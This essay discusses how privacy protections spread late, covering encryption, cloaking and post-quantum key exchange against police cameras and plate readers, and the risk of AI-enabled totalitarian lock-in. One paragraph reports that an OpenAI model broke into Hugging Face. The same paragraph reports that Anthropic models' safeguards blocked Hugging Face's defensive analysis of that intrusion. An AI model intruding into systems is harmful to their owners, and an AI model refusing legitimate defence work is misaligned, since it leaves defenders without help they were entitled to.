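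RSA, a method that has protected internet traffic for decades, shows how this can happen. The user picks two large prime numbers p and q and publishes their product N = pq and another number e. Anyone can encrypt a message m by computing the remainder when mᵉ is divided by N. To decrypt it, the user needs a secret number d for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 5 and q = 11, then N = 55. The values e = 3 and d = 27 work, since 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 40. The message 2 becomes 2³ = 8. The user computes 8²⁷, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 2, which is the original message. An eavesdropper who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can also calculate d and read everything. Factoring 55 is easy, but real keys have hundreds of digits, and their security depends on nobody being able to factor them.

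From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using Devin, the company's coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on machines that were otherwise idle.

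Many older systems used keys of 1,024 bits. The work required by the standard factoring method, the number field sieve, grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break such keys. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. One concerns factoring keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

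Most websites moved to 2,048-bit keys more than a decade ago. According to the formula, breaking one of these takes about a billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key, so they remain far beyond the reach of the same method. The upgrade protects messages sent since then, but not a message that an agency recorded in 2008 if it relied on a 1,024-bit key. The people who sent that message are in the same position as the early users of Fawkes, who could not regain their privacy by installing the new version.

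Many newer systems reduce the damage by agreeing on a fresh key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. An agency that later factors a website's long-term key still can't read the old conversations. To read them, it would have to break the method of agreeing on keys, and a large quantum computer could do that for the methods in common use until recently. Signal and some other services have already added protection against quantum computers, even though nobody is known to have one powerful enough. They were right to add it early, because anything sent before the change stays exposed.

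Encryption is still much more likely to keep working than cloaking. A cloaked photo has to remain recognisable to the user's friends, so it still contains the information that identifies the person, and a network that perceived faces as people do would find it. An encrypted message only has to make sense to someone with the key. Designers can also add a huge safety margin by making the key longer, whereas a stronger cloak soon starts to spoil the photo.

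### What a late tool can still protect

These cases suggest a general rule. A protection that can't be changed after someone releases a photo or message has to withstand every method anyone invents while the data is still useful. One that prevents collection, or that users can update before each new exposure, has to withstand only the methods that exist at the time.

Protecting an image with a cloak that can't be updated is harder than maintaining a protection that can. If each new recognition model has a 10% chance of defeating a particular cloak, independently of the others, the chance that the cloak survives n models is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten models and 12% after 20. With a protection that people can update, a failure exposes only what they reveal between the failure and the repair.

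| Protection | What the other side can keep | How long the protection has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | The altered photo | As long as the person looks similar |
| Encryption | The unreadable message | As long as the contents are sensitive |
| A disguise, if the operator keeps the video | The video | Until the operator deletes it |
| A disguise, if the operator deletes the video at once | Nothing | While the person is in view |
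| Not posting a photo | Nothing | No time at all |

Late protection is also worth more when old data doesn't help anyone to read new data. Someone who starts encrypting messages today protects future conversations almost completely, even if an agency has copies of all the earlier ones. Starting to cloak photos today helps very little, because a company can still use the old photos to recognise the same face. Location records are somewhere in between, because an old record of a phone's movements may well show where its owner lives and works, but not where the owner is now.

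Some of the tools that Buterin favours do well on this test. With local AI, for example, a company never receives the user's questions, so it cannot store them. Some zero-knowledge proofs of age have a similar advantage over an encrypted passport scan. The scan contains the visitor's name, and anyone who later breaks the encryption can read it. The strongest kind of zero-knowledge proof contains no information about the name, so no future computer could extract it.

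The same idea can work inside a camera. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 method called CamPro, which obscures people's identities before the camera stores a picture. If the camera discards the identifying details, later models won't be able to recover them. If it only disguises them, the protection may fail later, as it may with cloaked photos. A camera that saved only a count of passers-by would be safer still, but the police could not use it to look for anyone.

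Such a camera could start protecting people as soon as it was installed, even if that was late, but it would do nothing about pictures taken by the cameras it replaced. Refusing to post photos works only for people whose faces are not yet in a database. Few British adults are in that position, since the police have already searched passport photos.

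## Why one side adopts faster than the other

Encryption protects messages only from the day people start using it, so the speed of adoption matters as well as the strength of the cipher. A police force can often start using a new surveillance tool after one purchase, while a protective tool may need millions of people to each decide to use it. Yet some protective tools have spread much faster than facial recognition, usually because a few companies made that choice for their users.

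### The adoption curve

When many people decide separately whether to use a tool, the share who use it tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people have heard of the tool, faster as users influence others, and slowly again when mostly reluctant people remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where F(t) is the share of people using the tool at time t, m is the date when half of them use it, and k sets the speed. The share reaches 10% when e^(−k(t − m)) = 9, which happens (ln 9)/k years before m. It reaches 90% the same length of time after m. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2(ln 9)/k years, or about 4.4/k. If k is 0.5 a year, that is nearly nine years.

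A police force that buys facial recognition for cameras it already owns can skip this curve by switching the feature on for every camera on the same day, much as Hong Kong's police did in November 2026.

In a country with many separate police forces, though, adoption still follows a curve. In England and Wales, one force out of 43 was using live facial recognition in August 2016, and 13 were by March 2026. A logistic curve through those two points has an annual growth rate, k, of about 0.3, so going from 10% to 90% of forces would take more than 14 years. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the Home Office may speed up adoption. By paying for enough vans to give every force one, it has replaced dozens of local buying decisions with a single national one.

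### How many people have to act

Post-quantum key exchange is the best recent example of protection that spread quickly. It lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out.

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites. Early in 2024, 1.8% of the browsers and other programs connecting to it supported the method. By late October 2025, the method protected more than half of the traffic from human visitors, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). That growth gives a k of more than 2 a year, or about two years to go from 10% to 90%.

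The same curve would have passed 70% by April 2026, but Cloudflare (2026) reported just over 65% that month, perhaps because many of the remaining people have old devices. Later in 2026 Cloudflare put the share at over two thirds of browser traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which includes bots, put it at 57.3% of requests in the third quarter, up from 32.0% a year earlier.

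Decisions by a few companies produced most of this growth. Google turned the method on by default in Chrome for desktop in March 2024 and for Android that November. Mozilla did the same in Firefox for desktop that November, and Apple followed with its new operating systems in autumn 2025. Cloudflare had already enabled the method on its servers for nearly all its customers in 2022, so each browser update took effect immediately on a large part of the web.

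The preparation was much slower. Google first tried post-quantum encryption in Chrome in July 2016. In a larger trial two years later, a small share of connections broke because some network equipment couldn't handle a browser's first message unless it fit in a single packet. Post-quantum encryption makes that message longer, and the current version sends 1,216 bytes of key data instead of 32. Cloudflare thinks Google would probably have begun the rollout about five years earlier if the equipment had worked properly.

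Adoption has also been slower where many people have to act. Most websites that use Cloudflare also have their own computer, called an origin server, that supplies the pages. In 2023 only 0.5% of these servers supported post-quantum key exchange, and two years later the share was still only 3.7%. Cloudflare said this was because "many more people have to do something". *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports that the share had reached 12.8% by September 2026. Cloudflare now tests origin servers every day and uses the strongest method each one supports, without the owner configuring anything. It can't do this for servers whose software is too old, so many pages still travel part of the way with weaker protection.

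### Who pays and who benefits

A browser will trust an encrypted connection to a website only if the site has a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to it. Before Let's Encrypt, site owners had to buy certificates and install them by hand, although much of the benefit went to their visitors. Let's Encrypt, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, began issuing free certificates automatically in September 2015. Five sponsors, including Mozilla and Cisco, had provided the initial resources.

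The worldwide share of page loads that used encryption rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years (ISRG, 2025). That is close to the pace of a curve with k = 0.5, except that the share then stopped rising. In the United States it is about 95%. In its annual letter, ISRG (2025) gives a higher starting figure of 39%, perhaps because it counts from a later date. ISRG also says that Let's Encrypt cannot claim all the credit. Companies that host many websites, such as Shopify and Squarespace, helped by adopting Let's Encrypt's certificates, so their customers did not each have to arrange one.

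Police who buy cameras get much of the benefit themselves, while the loss of privacy falls mostly on other people. Sellers and governments can also make cameras easier to adopt by covering the cost. Sumpter Township in Michigan, for example, began with a free trial of Flock Safety's number plate cameras in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026).

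Texas helped pay for licence plate readers until the governor told state agencies to stop. Plano then disabled its cameras, and Stephens County cancelled its plans before installing any. Both cases come from a database of cancelled contracts kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers.

### Equipment that needs only new software

Police can add functions to cameras and databases they already have, especially if one company supplies them all. Berkeley, California, already had a contract with Flock for licence plate readers when its police proposed buying the company's fixed cameras and drones. In a March 2026 letter, the city's police oversight board warned that these purchases would put all the department's active surveillance on a single platform (City of Berkeley, 2026). A new search tool on that platform could then cover plate records,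 street cameras, residents' video feeds and drone footage at once.

Software updates can also spread protections, but only to devices whose makers or owners want them. Post-quantum key exchange spread mostly through such updates. Post-quantum certificates, the next stage, will take longer because the organisations that issue certificates need new hardware, then audits and approval from browser makers. In 2025, Cloudflare doubted that all browsers would trust these certificates before 2027.

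The owner of a street camera decides which updates it gets. An update that blurs faces before the camera stores them could protect passers-by as quickly as a different update could identify those people, but passers-by cannot install it.

### Protection that is on by default

Encrypted email had existed for decades by 2016, but setting it up took technical knowledge that most people did not have (Fortune, 2016). WhatsApp instead began adding end-to-end encryption to ordinary messages in 2014 and had extended it to calls, photos and everything else in the app by April 2016 (MacRumors, 2016). The digital rights group EFF reported that the final update went out on 31 March, five days before the company announced it.

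More than a billion people used WhatsApp when it turned on end-to-end encryption by default. They only had to keep the app up to date to get it, according to WhatsApp's *end-to-end encryption*. By February 2020 WhatsApp had two billion users, and encryption was still on by default, according to Facebook's *Two Billion Users* (2020).

Instagram has the same owner, Meta, but it only offered encryption as an option. Few people knew about the setting, and turning it on took four steps, according to EFF. Meta removed it in May 2026, saying that very few people had chosen it. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) argues that low use was the predictable result of hiding the feature and offering it only in some regions. Sifaoui adds that a feature almost nobody uses is easy to remove because few people will complain.

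Meta may have had other reasons. Without encryption it can scan messages, respond to police requests and moderate content automatically. A US law that requires platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent came into force 11 days after the change. Default encryption also had a drawback, because Meta had projected that it could cut the company's reports of child abuse by about 65%. Encrypting by default spreads protection quickly, but it depends on a company that may have strong reasons to refuse.

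### Tools that need other users

An encrypted messenger protects a conversation only if both people use it. If 30% of people use one and people talk to each other at random, both people have it in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. Protecting half of all pairs would require 71% of people to use it. Groups are harder to protect, because at 30% adoption, all five members of a random group would have the app only about 0.24% of the time.

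Friends persuade each other to install messaging apps, so users cluster rather than being spread at random. Activists who all install Signal can protect every conversation among themselves, however few other people have it. But they can't use it to protect conversations with relatives who don't have it, and someone who installs it before any of their friends gains almost nothing.

WhatsApp avoided this problem because its users could already talk to each other when the encryption arrived. Post-quantum key exchange avoided it by having new browsers use the older method when they connect to old servers, so upgrading first doesn't break the connection.

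A street camera works without the cooperation of the people it films, but shared databases become more useful as more police forces join. Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). An agency that shares records with others can follow a car well beyond its own cameras. That advantage shrinks when agencies leave. When Richmond, Virginia, announced in October 2026 that it would not renew its contract, the mayor called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it, according to the Institute for Justice.

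### Benefits that nobody sees

Fortune (2026) reported Flock's claim that its cameras helped police close roughly a million investigations in a year and find about 10,000 missing people. Police would have solved some of those cases anyway. But cameras are still easier to argue for than encryption, because a police chief can tell the council about a particular missing child, while nobody can name a person whom encryption saved from arrest.

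Automatic protection can gain users without a visible benefit, but someone still has to persuade sponsors to fund it. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, wants its certificates to work so smoothly that website owners never think about them, but it worries that people will then take the service for granted and stop funding it.

The harms of surveillance are also usually hard to see until someone documents them. In August 2026 a Washington Post investigation found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misusing plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. Such cases give opponents of the cameras specific stories of their own.

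### What the fast cases have in common

| Protection | Preparation | How far it spread | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free web certificates | Announced in November 2014, first issued in September 2015 | Encrypted page loads rose from under 30% to about 80% in some five years | Website owners and hosting companies |
| WhatsApp encryption | 2014 to 2016 | More than a billion users, as they updated the app | One company |
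| Post-quantum key exchange in browsers | 2016 to 2024 | 1.8% to over 50% in less than two years, and over two thirds by 2026 | A few browser makers and network operators |
| Post-quantum key exchange on origin servers | Available through Cloudflare from 2023 | 0.5% to 12.8% in three years | The administrator of each server |
| Fawkes | Released in July 2020 | About 500,000 downloads in nine months | Each user, for every photo |

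Web certificates, WhatsApp's encryption and post-quantum browsers were all free for ordinary users and required almost no effort from them. People could keep using the same websites and talking to the same friends. In each case, engineers had spent months or years on the work before the public noticed any change.

Fawkes was also free, but it was downloaded only 500,000 times, or once for every 2,000 people who got encryption from WhatsApp in 2016. Users had to cloak every photo themselves. A social network could have done this for them, but the cloaks would still have been weak against newer recognition models.

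In all the successful cases, the data passes through software whose makers were willing to protect it. We can therefore learn little from encryption by default about defending against face recognition in the street, where the camera's owner wants to identify people.

### Why small organisations adopt defences late

Cybersecurity is the best-studied case of late adoption, because companies have had to defend against hackers for decades. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call those that rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install security updates "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff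 any cybersecurity training in the past year.

This neglect can be rational for the company. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it £50,000 and its customers another £500,000, and that it could prevent the attack by spending £5,000 a year. The company's expected loss is £1,000 a year, so it saves money by doing nothing, although it and its customers together expect to lose £11,000 a year. If AI makes attacks cheaper and the chance rises to 20%, the company expects to lose £10,000 a year, and the defence becomes worth buying.

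But the firm may not notice that its risk has changed. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled hackers has protected many poorly defended organisations until now, and that AI will remove this protection. They expect companies to invest more in security, but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage.

People may likewise neglect their own privacy because their individual risk seems too small to justify learning a new tool. They also get less warning than a business, which knows somebody has attacked it when its computers stop working. A person may never find out that the police have searched for their face or phone records.

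### Giving defenders better tools first

One proposed remedy is differential access, which means shaping who gets advanced AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who work on AI policy and security, coined the term in 2025. Defenders can be given a model earlier, a more capable version, or help turning it into a usable tool.

By 2026 AI companies were trying the first two. In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group that included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI offers approved defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) welcome the head start this gives defenders but find that neither company has a concrete strategy for the organisations that need help most. The paper gives no figures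 for attacks prevented, so the clearest achievement so far is that some important software makers can look for flaws in their own code before attackers have similar tools.

That could still protect many people, since Apple can send a repair to every supported iPhone. A hospital with old or custom software benefits much less, because it has to test each repair in case it disrupts patient care and needs staff to supervise a new AI tool. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals.

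The head start may be short. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models anyone can download are about eight months behind the most advanced ones. With that lag, a model comparable to the one Anthropic shared in April would be publicly available around December 2026.

Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI agents, but safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack. The company had to use Chinese models instead. Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity researcher, describes the episode in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers because it is better at detection than deception. But until most defenders have adopted it, he expects attackers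 to find plenty of easy targets, especially among small and medium-sized businesses.

### What slows surveillance down

Police forces share some of these weaknesses. They have to find money, negotiate contracts and sometimes get approval from a council or an oversight board. A free trial can postpone those steps but doesn't always avoid them. In August, about four months after the trial began, Sumpter's police dropped Flock's cameras because of public feedback.

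Another obstacle is that custody images, passport photographs and plate records may belong to different agencies, with different formats and rules. Using a single supplier can make these records much easier to combine, as Berkeley's proposed purchases show, but sharing them can cause political problems. Hutto, Texas, stopped using Flock in September 2026 partly because other agencies could search its data without being bound by its police department's policies.

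Staff are a third limit, though, as in Croydon, a shortage of officers restricts arrests much more than record-keeping.

Local opposition grew quickly in 2026. According to TechSpot, the campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 American cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The Institute for Justice's count, which starts in 2025 and includes other suppliers, had reached 284 local governments by 22 October. Both totals are far higher than the ten or so cases in summaries of local news, but 284 is still less than 6% of the number of agencies that had contracts with Flock in February.

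Opponents of surveillance have one advantage over people who promote protective tools, because a single vote can be enough to shut down a system without each resident having to install anything. In September 2026, the city council of El Paso, Texas, voted unanimously to shut down a network of 150 cameras and to require its own approval for any new ones.

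## Whether mass surveillance can be undone once it is in place

El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras with a single vote. If people everywhere could end surveillance as easily, responding late would mean losing some years of privacy and little else. Amodei argues for urgency on the assumption that some of the damage will be permanent.

### How the window can close

Nobody can take back data that someone else has copied. Face search engines have already copied photos on a huge scale. Removing a city's cameras may not recover its data either. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police announced that they would not renew their contract with Flock because its terms gave the company ownership of the data, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. If a city has accepted such terms, the company can keep the records after the cameras are gone.

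Institutions can also come to depend on a surveillance system. If a police force hires fewer officers because software does part of their work, it may need years to recruit and train replacements. There is some evidence of this in China, where police hiring fell after purchases of facial recognition. But many American police forces have given up plate readers within weeks, so they cannot have depended on them very heavily.

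The most serious possibility is that a government becomes so good at finding its opponents that they can no longer organise, even to demand that it delete data or remove cameras. This would be lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse. Researchers have measured a weaker version, in which surveillance makes unrest less common. Nobody can confirm that lock-in is permanent, because a regime that has lasted 80 years may still fall next year.

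### What ended past dictatorships

The economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make a dictatorship permanent in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He focuses on totalitarian governments, which go further than most dictatorships by trying to remake people and control nearly every part of their lives.

In Caplan's account, popular revolt played little part in ending or softening totalitarian rule. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them. Their successors softened the systems they left. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control and ended the Soviet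 Union.

Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith largely because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea does. But it then learns little from other countries and falls behind them, until they could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian government would escape this dilemma if no free countries were left, so Caplan worries most about a world government.

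Caplan also concludes that better surveillance "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", which undermines part of the case for urgency. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the country in fear without AI by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to the regime was a secret sceptic rising to the top of the party, and cameras would not have exposed one. Caplan is more concerned about brain scans that detect disloyal officials, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive for centuries.

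AI weakens this argument. In 2008 surveillance mostly recorded what people did. A model that had read an official's messages for 20 years might estimate the official's private opinions, as Amodei expects AI to do for whole populations. That would be closer to Caplan's brain scan than to a camera. But the Soviet leaders may have had enough information. Caplan blames them for not making it their top priority to stay in power, since they could have considered only hardliners for Gorbachev's job.

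The theory is also based on very few cases. Caplan himself treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point, because the events were so closely connected. North Korea fits the theory badly, as the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son without much liberalisation.

Less extreme dictatorships may be harder to end in this way. Caplan notes that they have been quite durable, because many of them are prosperous enough for their officials to visit richer countries without losing faith. He includes China after Mao in this group. Comparison with freer countries may therefore do little to change China's government, which has probably invested more in surveillance than any other.

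### How AI might remove each obstacle

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes and describes how advanced AI might counter each one. It gives internal resistance more weight than Caplan does. The last column adds what could still go wrong for the ruler.

| What has ended regimes | How AI might prevent it | How the ruler could still fail |
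|---|---|---|
| Competition from other countries | A decisive lead in weapons and cyberattacks | Rivals catch up, or act together before the lead is decisive |
| Resistance at home | Software finds organisers early, and autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders | The people who run the software turn against the ruler |
| The ruler's death or retirement | Life extension, or an AI that carries on the ruler's policies | The AI does something the ruler did not intend |

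A human heir may have different opinions from the ruler, but a ruler who chose an AI as successor could store many identical copies of it and have them correct one another. Suppose that each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and that the majority overrules and repairs any copy that differs. The chance that at least two become corrupted in the same year is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million.

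Keeping three copies protects the AI only against copying errors. If the ruler had chosen its goals badly, all three copies would agree on the wrong policy. The AI would also have to interpret old instructions in situations the ruler never imagined, while keeping control of an economy and an army.

### How likely permanent totalitarianism is

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. He admits this involves guesswork. The figure depends mostly on politics. He lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. If those were the only two possible outcomes, his 5% would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government.

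Technology matters less in his estimate. He would put the risk at 3% if cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality became available and parents remained free to decide how to use it, and at 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

80,000 Hours gives a lower figure of about 0.3% over roughly the next century, which is the product of three guesses:

- a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to stay in power indefinitely
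- a 25% chance that somebody tries to use it for this
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

The two estimates are closer than they look, because they cover different periods. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over ten centuries, the risk in each would be 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. Clare's first number may also be too low after two years of rapid AI progress. Raising it to 75% would bring the total to about 0.9%.

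Clare's figure for success is low partly because he expects other countries and the regime's own citizens to resist, so it would be a mistake to use it as a reason not to resist. Success also requires the ruler to gain a decisive advantage over rivals. The profile considers a dictatorship that makes itself permanent in one large country, perhaps with bought or stolen technology, and suggests this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Neither percentage measures that risk on its own.

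Both estimates also use a very strict standard for permanence. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a dystopia a "dark age" rather than an existential catastrophe if humanity still has all its opportunities after the dystopia ends. A 50-year dark age could still take up most of a person's adult life. For someone deciding whether to restrict police cameras, a dictatorship of that length is a much more practical worry than one lasting millennia.

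### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance suppresses unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used a database of world news reports to find 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

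Police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, was one standard deviation higher, purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.) Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

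It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police do not control. For example, when there was unrest elsewhere in China, thunder helped to predict whether there would be unrest locally. They then tested if weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect in places where the police already owned more facial recognition.

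Without its control variables, their equation is

U = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(W × A)

Here U is the amount of unrest, W is how strongly the weather favours unrest, and A is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from the average. The effect of the weather is b₂ + b₃A, and the researchers estimated b₂ at 0.92 and b₃ at −0.23. In a place with an average amount of facial recognition (A = 0), a one standard deviation increase in W raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology (A = 1), it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less.

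The effect was larger where the police had also bought cameras. A one standard deviation increase in the combined measure reduced the influence of the weather from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras without facial recognition did not effectively suppress unrest. This fits the idea that the cost of watching footage used to limit surveillance more than the cost of recording it.

The police did not buy the technology at random, so something else could explain the result. For example, a well-run local government might both buy more AI and give people less to protest about. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools, hospitals and banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. A recent history of unrest did not explain the result either.

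The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With all the economic controls included, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 2% to about 54%. The news reports must also have missed many small protests. Censorship could distort the results, although they were similar for protests, demands and threats, which the authorities probably censor to different degrees.

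Unrest in response to the weather fell by a quarter, which is far from the end of organised opposition. The researchers do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI. But their data end in 2020, before there were language models that could read a whole city's messages, so the data are a poor guide to what the police could do now.

The paper is also the main evidence that police come to depend on such systems. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology was replacing some of the officers who might have refused an order. Nobody has tested what happens when a Chinese force gives the technology up, so the departments may still be able to manage without it.

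Suppliers also gained. Two years after its first contract with the police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, a 49% increase. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for better surveillance tools in others, and a company that depends on police contracts has good reason to lobby against cancelling them.

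### Protests under heavy surveillance

Recent protests suggest that people can still organise in heavily watched countries, though at great risk. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Police later traced some protesters through their phones. But within weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions and shut down an app that tracked people's travel. The protests were only one reason for this. The virus was also already spreading out of control, and the restrictions were hurting the economy.

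The travel app is a rare example of an autocracy withdrawing a mass surveillance system. The phone companies said they would delete its data, but outsiders could not check whether they did. The police kept the cameras and phone records they had used to trace the protesters.

Iran's government had used cameras and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves, but nationwide protests still broke out in December 2025. Security forces suppressed them in January by killing thousands of people. In Russia, where police have traced protesters with facial recognition for years, some students chanted unauthorised slogans at the Moscow rally in October 2026.

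In all three countries, surveillance seems to have helped the authorities punish people after protests more than it helped prevent the protests. But none of these movements removed a government. It's also impossible to count the protests that never happened because a potential organiser was afraid or the police had already found them. The Chinese weather study is valuable because it estimates this missing unrest.

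### Heavily watched regimes that fell

East Germany was one of the most closely watched societies in history. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 residents. It also had well over 150,000 informants, who reported on churches, workplaces and their own families. The Stasi knew a great deal about the small opposition groups.

This did not save the regime. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces stationed there did not shoot. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government, and thousands of East Germans were already leaving through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The loss of outside support fits Caplan's theory, but the crowds mattered too.

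The Stasi's leaders knew in the autumn of 1989 that people were marching. Their main problem was that somebody had to be willing to fire on the marchers. Better facial recognition would have helped the Stasi identify the crowd, and perhaps arrest its organisers months earlier, but it would not have made the officials in Leipzig who held back more willing to use force. Armed drones controlled by a few loyal officers might have made those officials' cooperation unnecessary, so automated force could matter more for lock-in than automated surveillance.

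Bashar al-Assad's Syria is a more recent case. Several rival intelligence agencies spied on Syrians for decades and tortured many of the people they arrested. This surveillance helped keep Assad in power, but it did not stop much of his army from abandoning the fight in late 2024, when armed rebels overthrew the government in less than two weeks. Like East Germany, Syria had lost much of its outside support, because Russia, its main military backer since 2015, was preoccupied with the war in Ukraine, and other conflicts had weakened Assad's remaining allies.

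These governments relied mainly on people to spy, so what happened to them is weak evidence about a government that relies on AI. Informants, like soldiers, can lie, lose interest or change sides. Software has none of these weaknesses, although the people who operate it do.

The Stasi's records survived the state that collected them. When staff began destroying files, protesters occupied the offices to stop them, and since 1992 people have been able to read what the Stasi wrote about them. Removing a government does not erase its data, but the next government can decide who sees it. That worked in Germany because the new state was a democracy, but a new dictator could have used the same files to find enemies.

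### American cities that gave up their plate readers

The clearest examples of governments withdrawing surveillance come from the United States, where many cancelled contracts for Flock's licence plate readers in 2026. Cancellations continued into December. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), an NBC report republished by PANA, a local advocacy group. Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a police officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. The council leader in Columbus, Ohio, announced on 2 December that the city would stop using plate readers when its contract expires on Christmas Day, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

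Contract expiry dates made many of these decisions easier. Fort Wayne's contract came up for renewal in the summer, and its council voted 8–0 against the cameras after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave notice that it would not renew about five weeks before its contract ended (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). When a contract has to be renewed, supporters of the cameras must win another vote to keep them, whereas if a city owned its cameras outright, opponents would have to win a vote to remove them.

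A cancelled contract does not always mean less surveillance, because a city can hire another company. Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, points out that Flock has competitors. But Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its licence plate readers in August and said it would not replace them. Albany, California, turned down a contract with Motorola that would have given it fewer cameras than before, according to Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*. Florida barred every company's plate readers from state highways, as Smalley reports.

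It can also be hard to tell whether the cameras are off. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, the source of one of the main national counts, includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew. Its dates show roughly when officials voted or made an announcement, not when the cameras stopped recording. A suspension may also be brief. In September 2025, Evanston, Illinois, ordered Flock to stop after the company put back cameras it had taken down at the city's request. Because cities usually rent the cameras, the company can remove them quickly, but it also controls the equipment.

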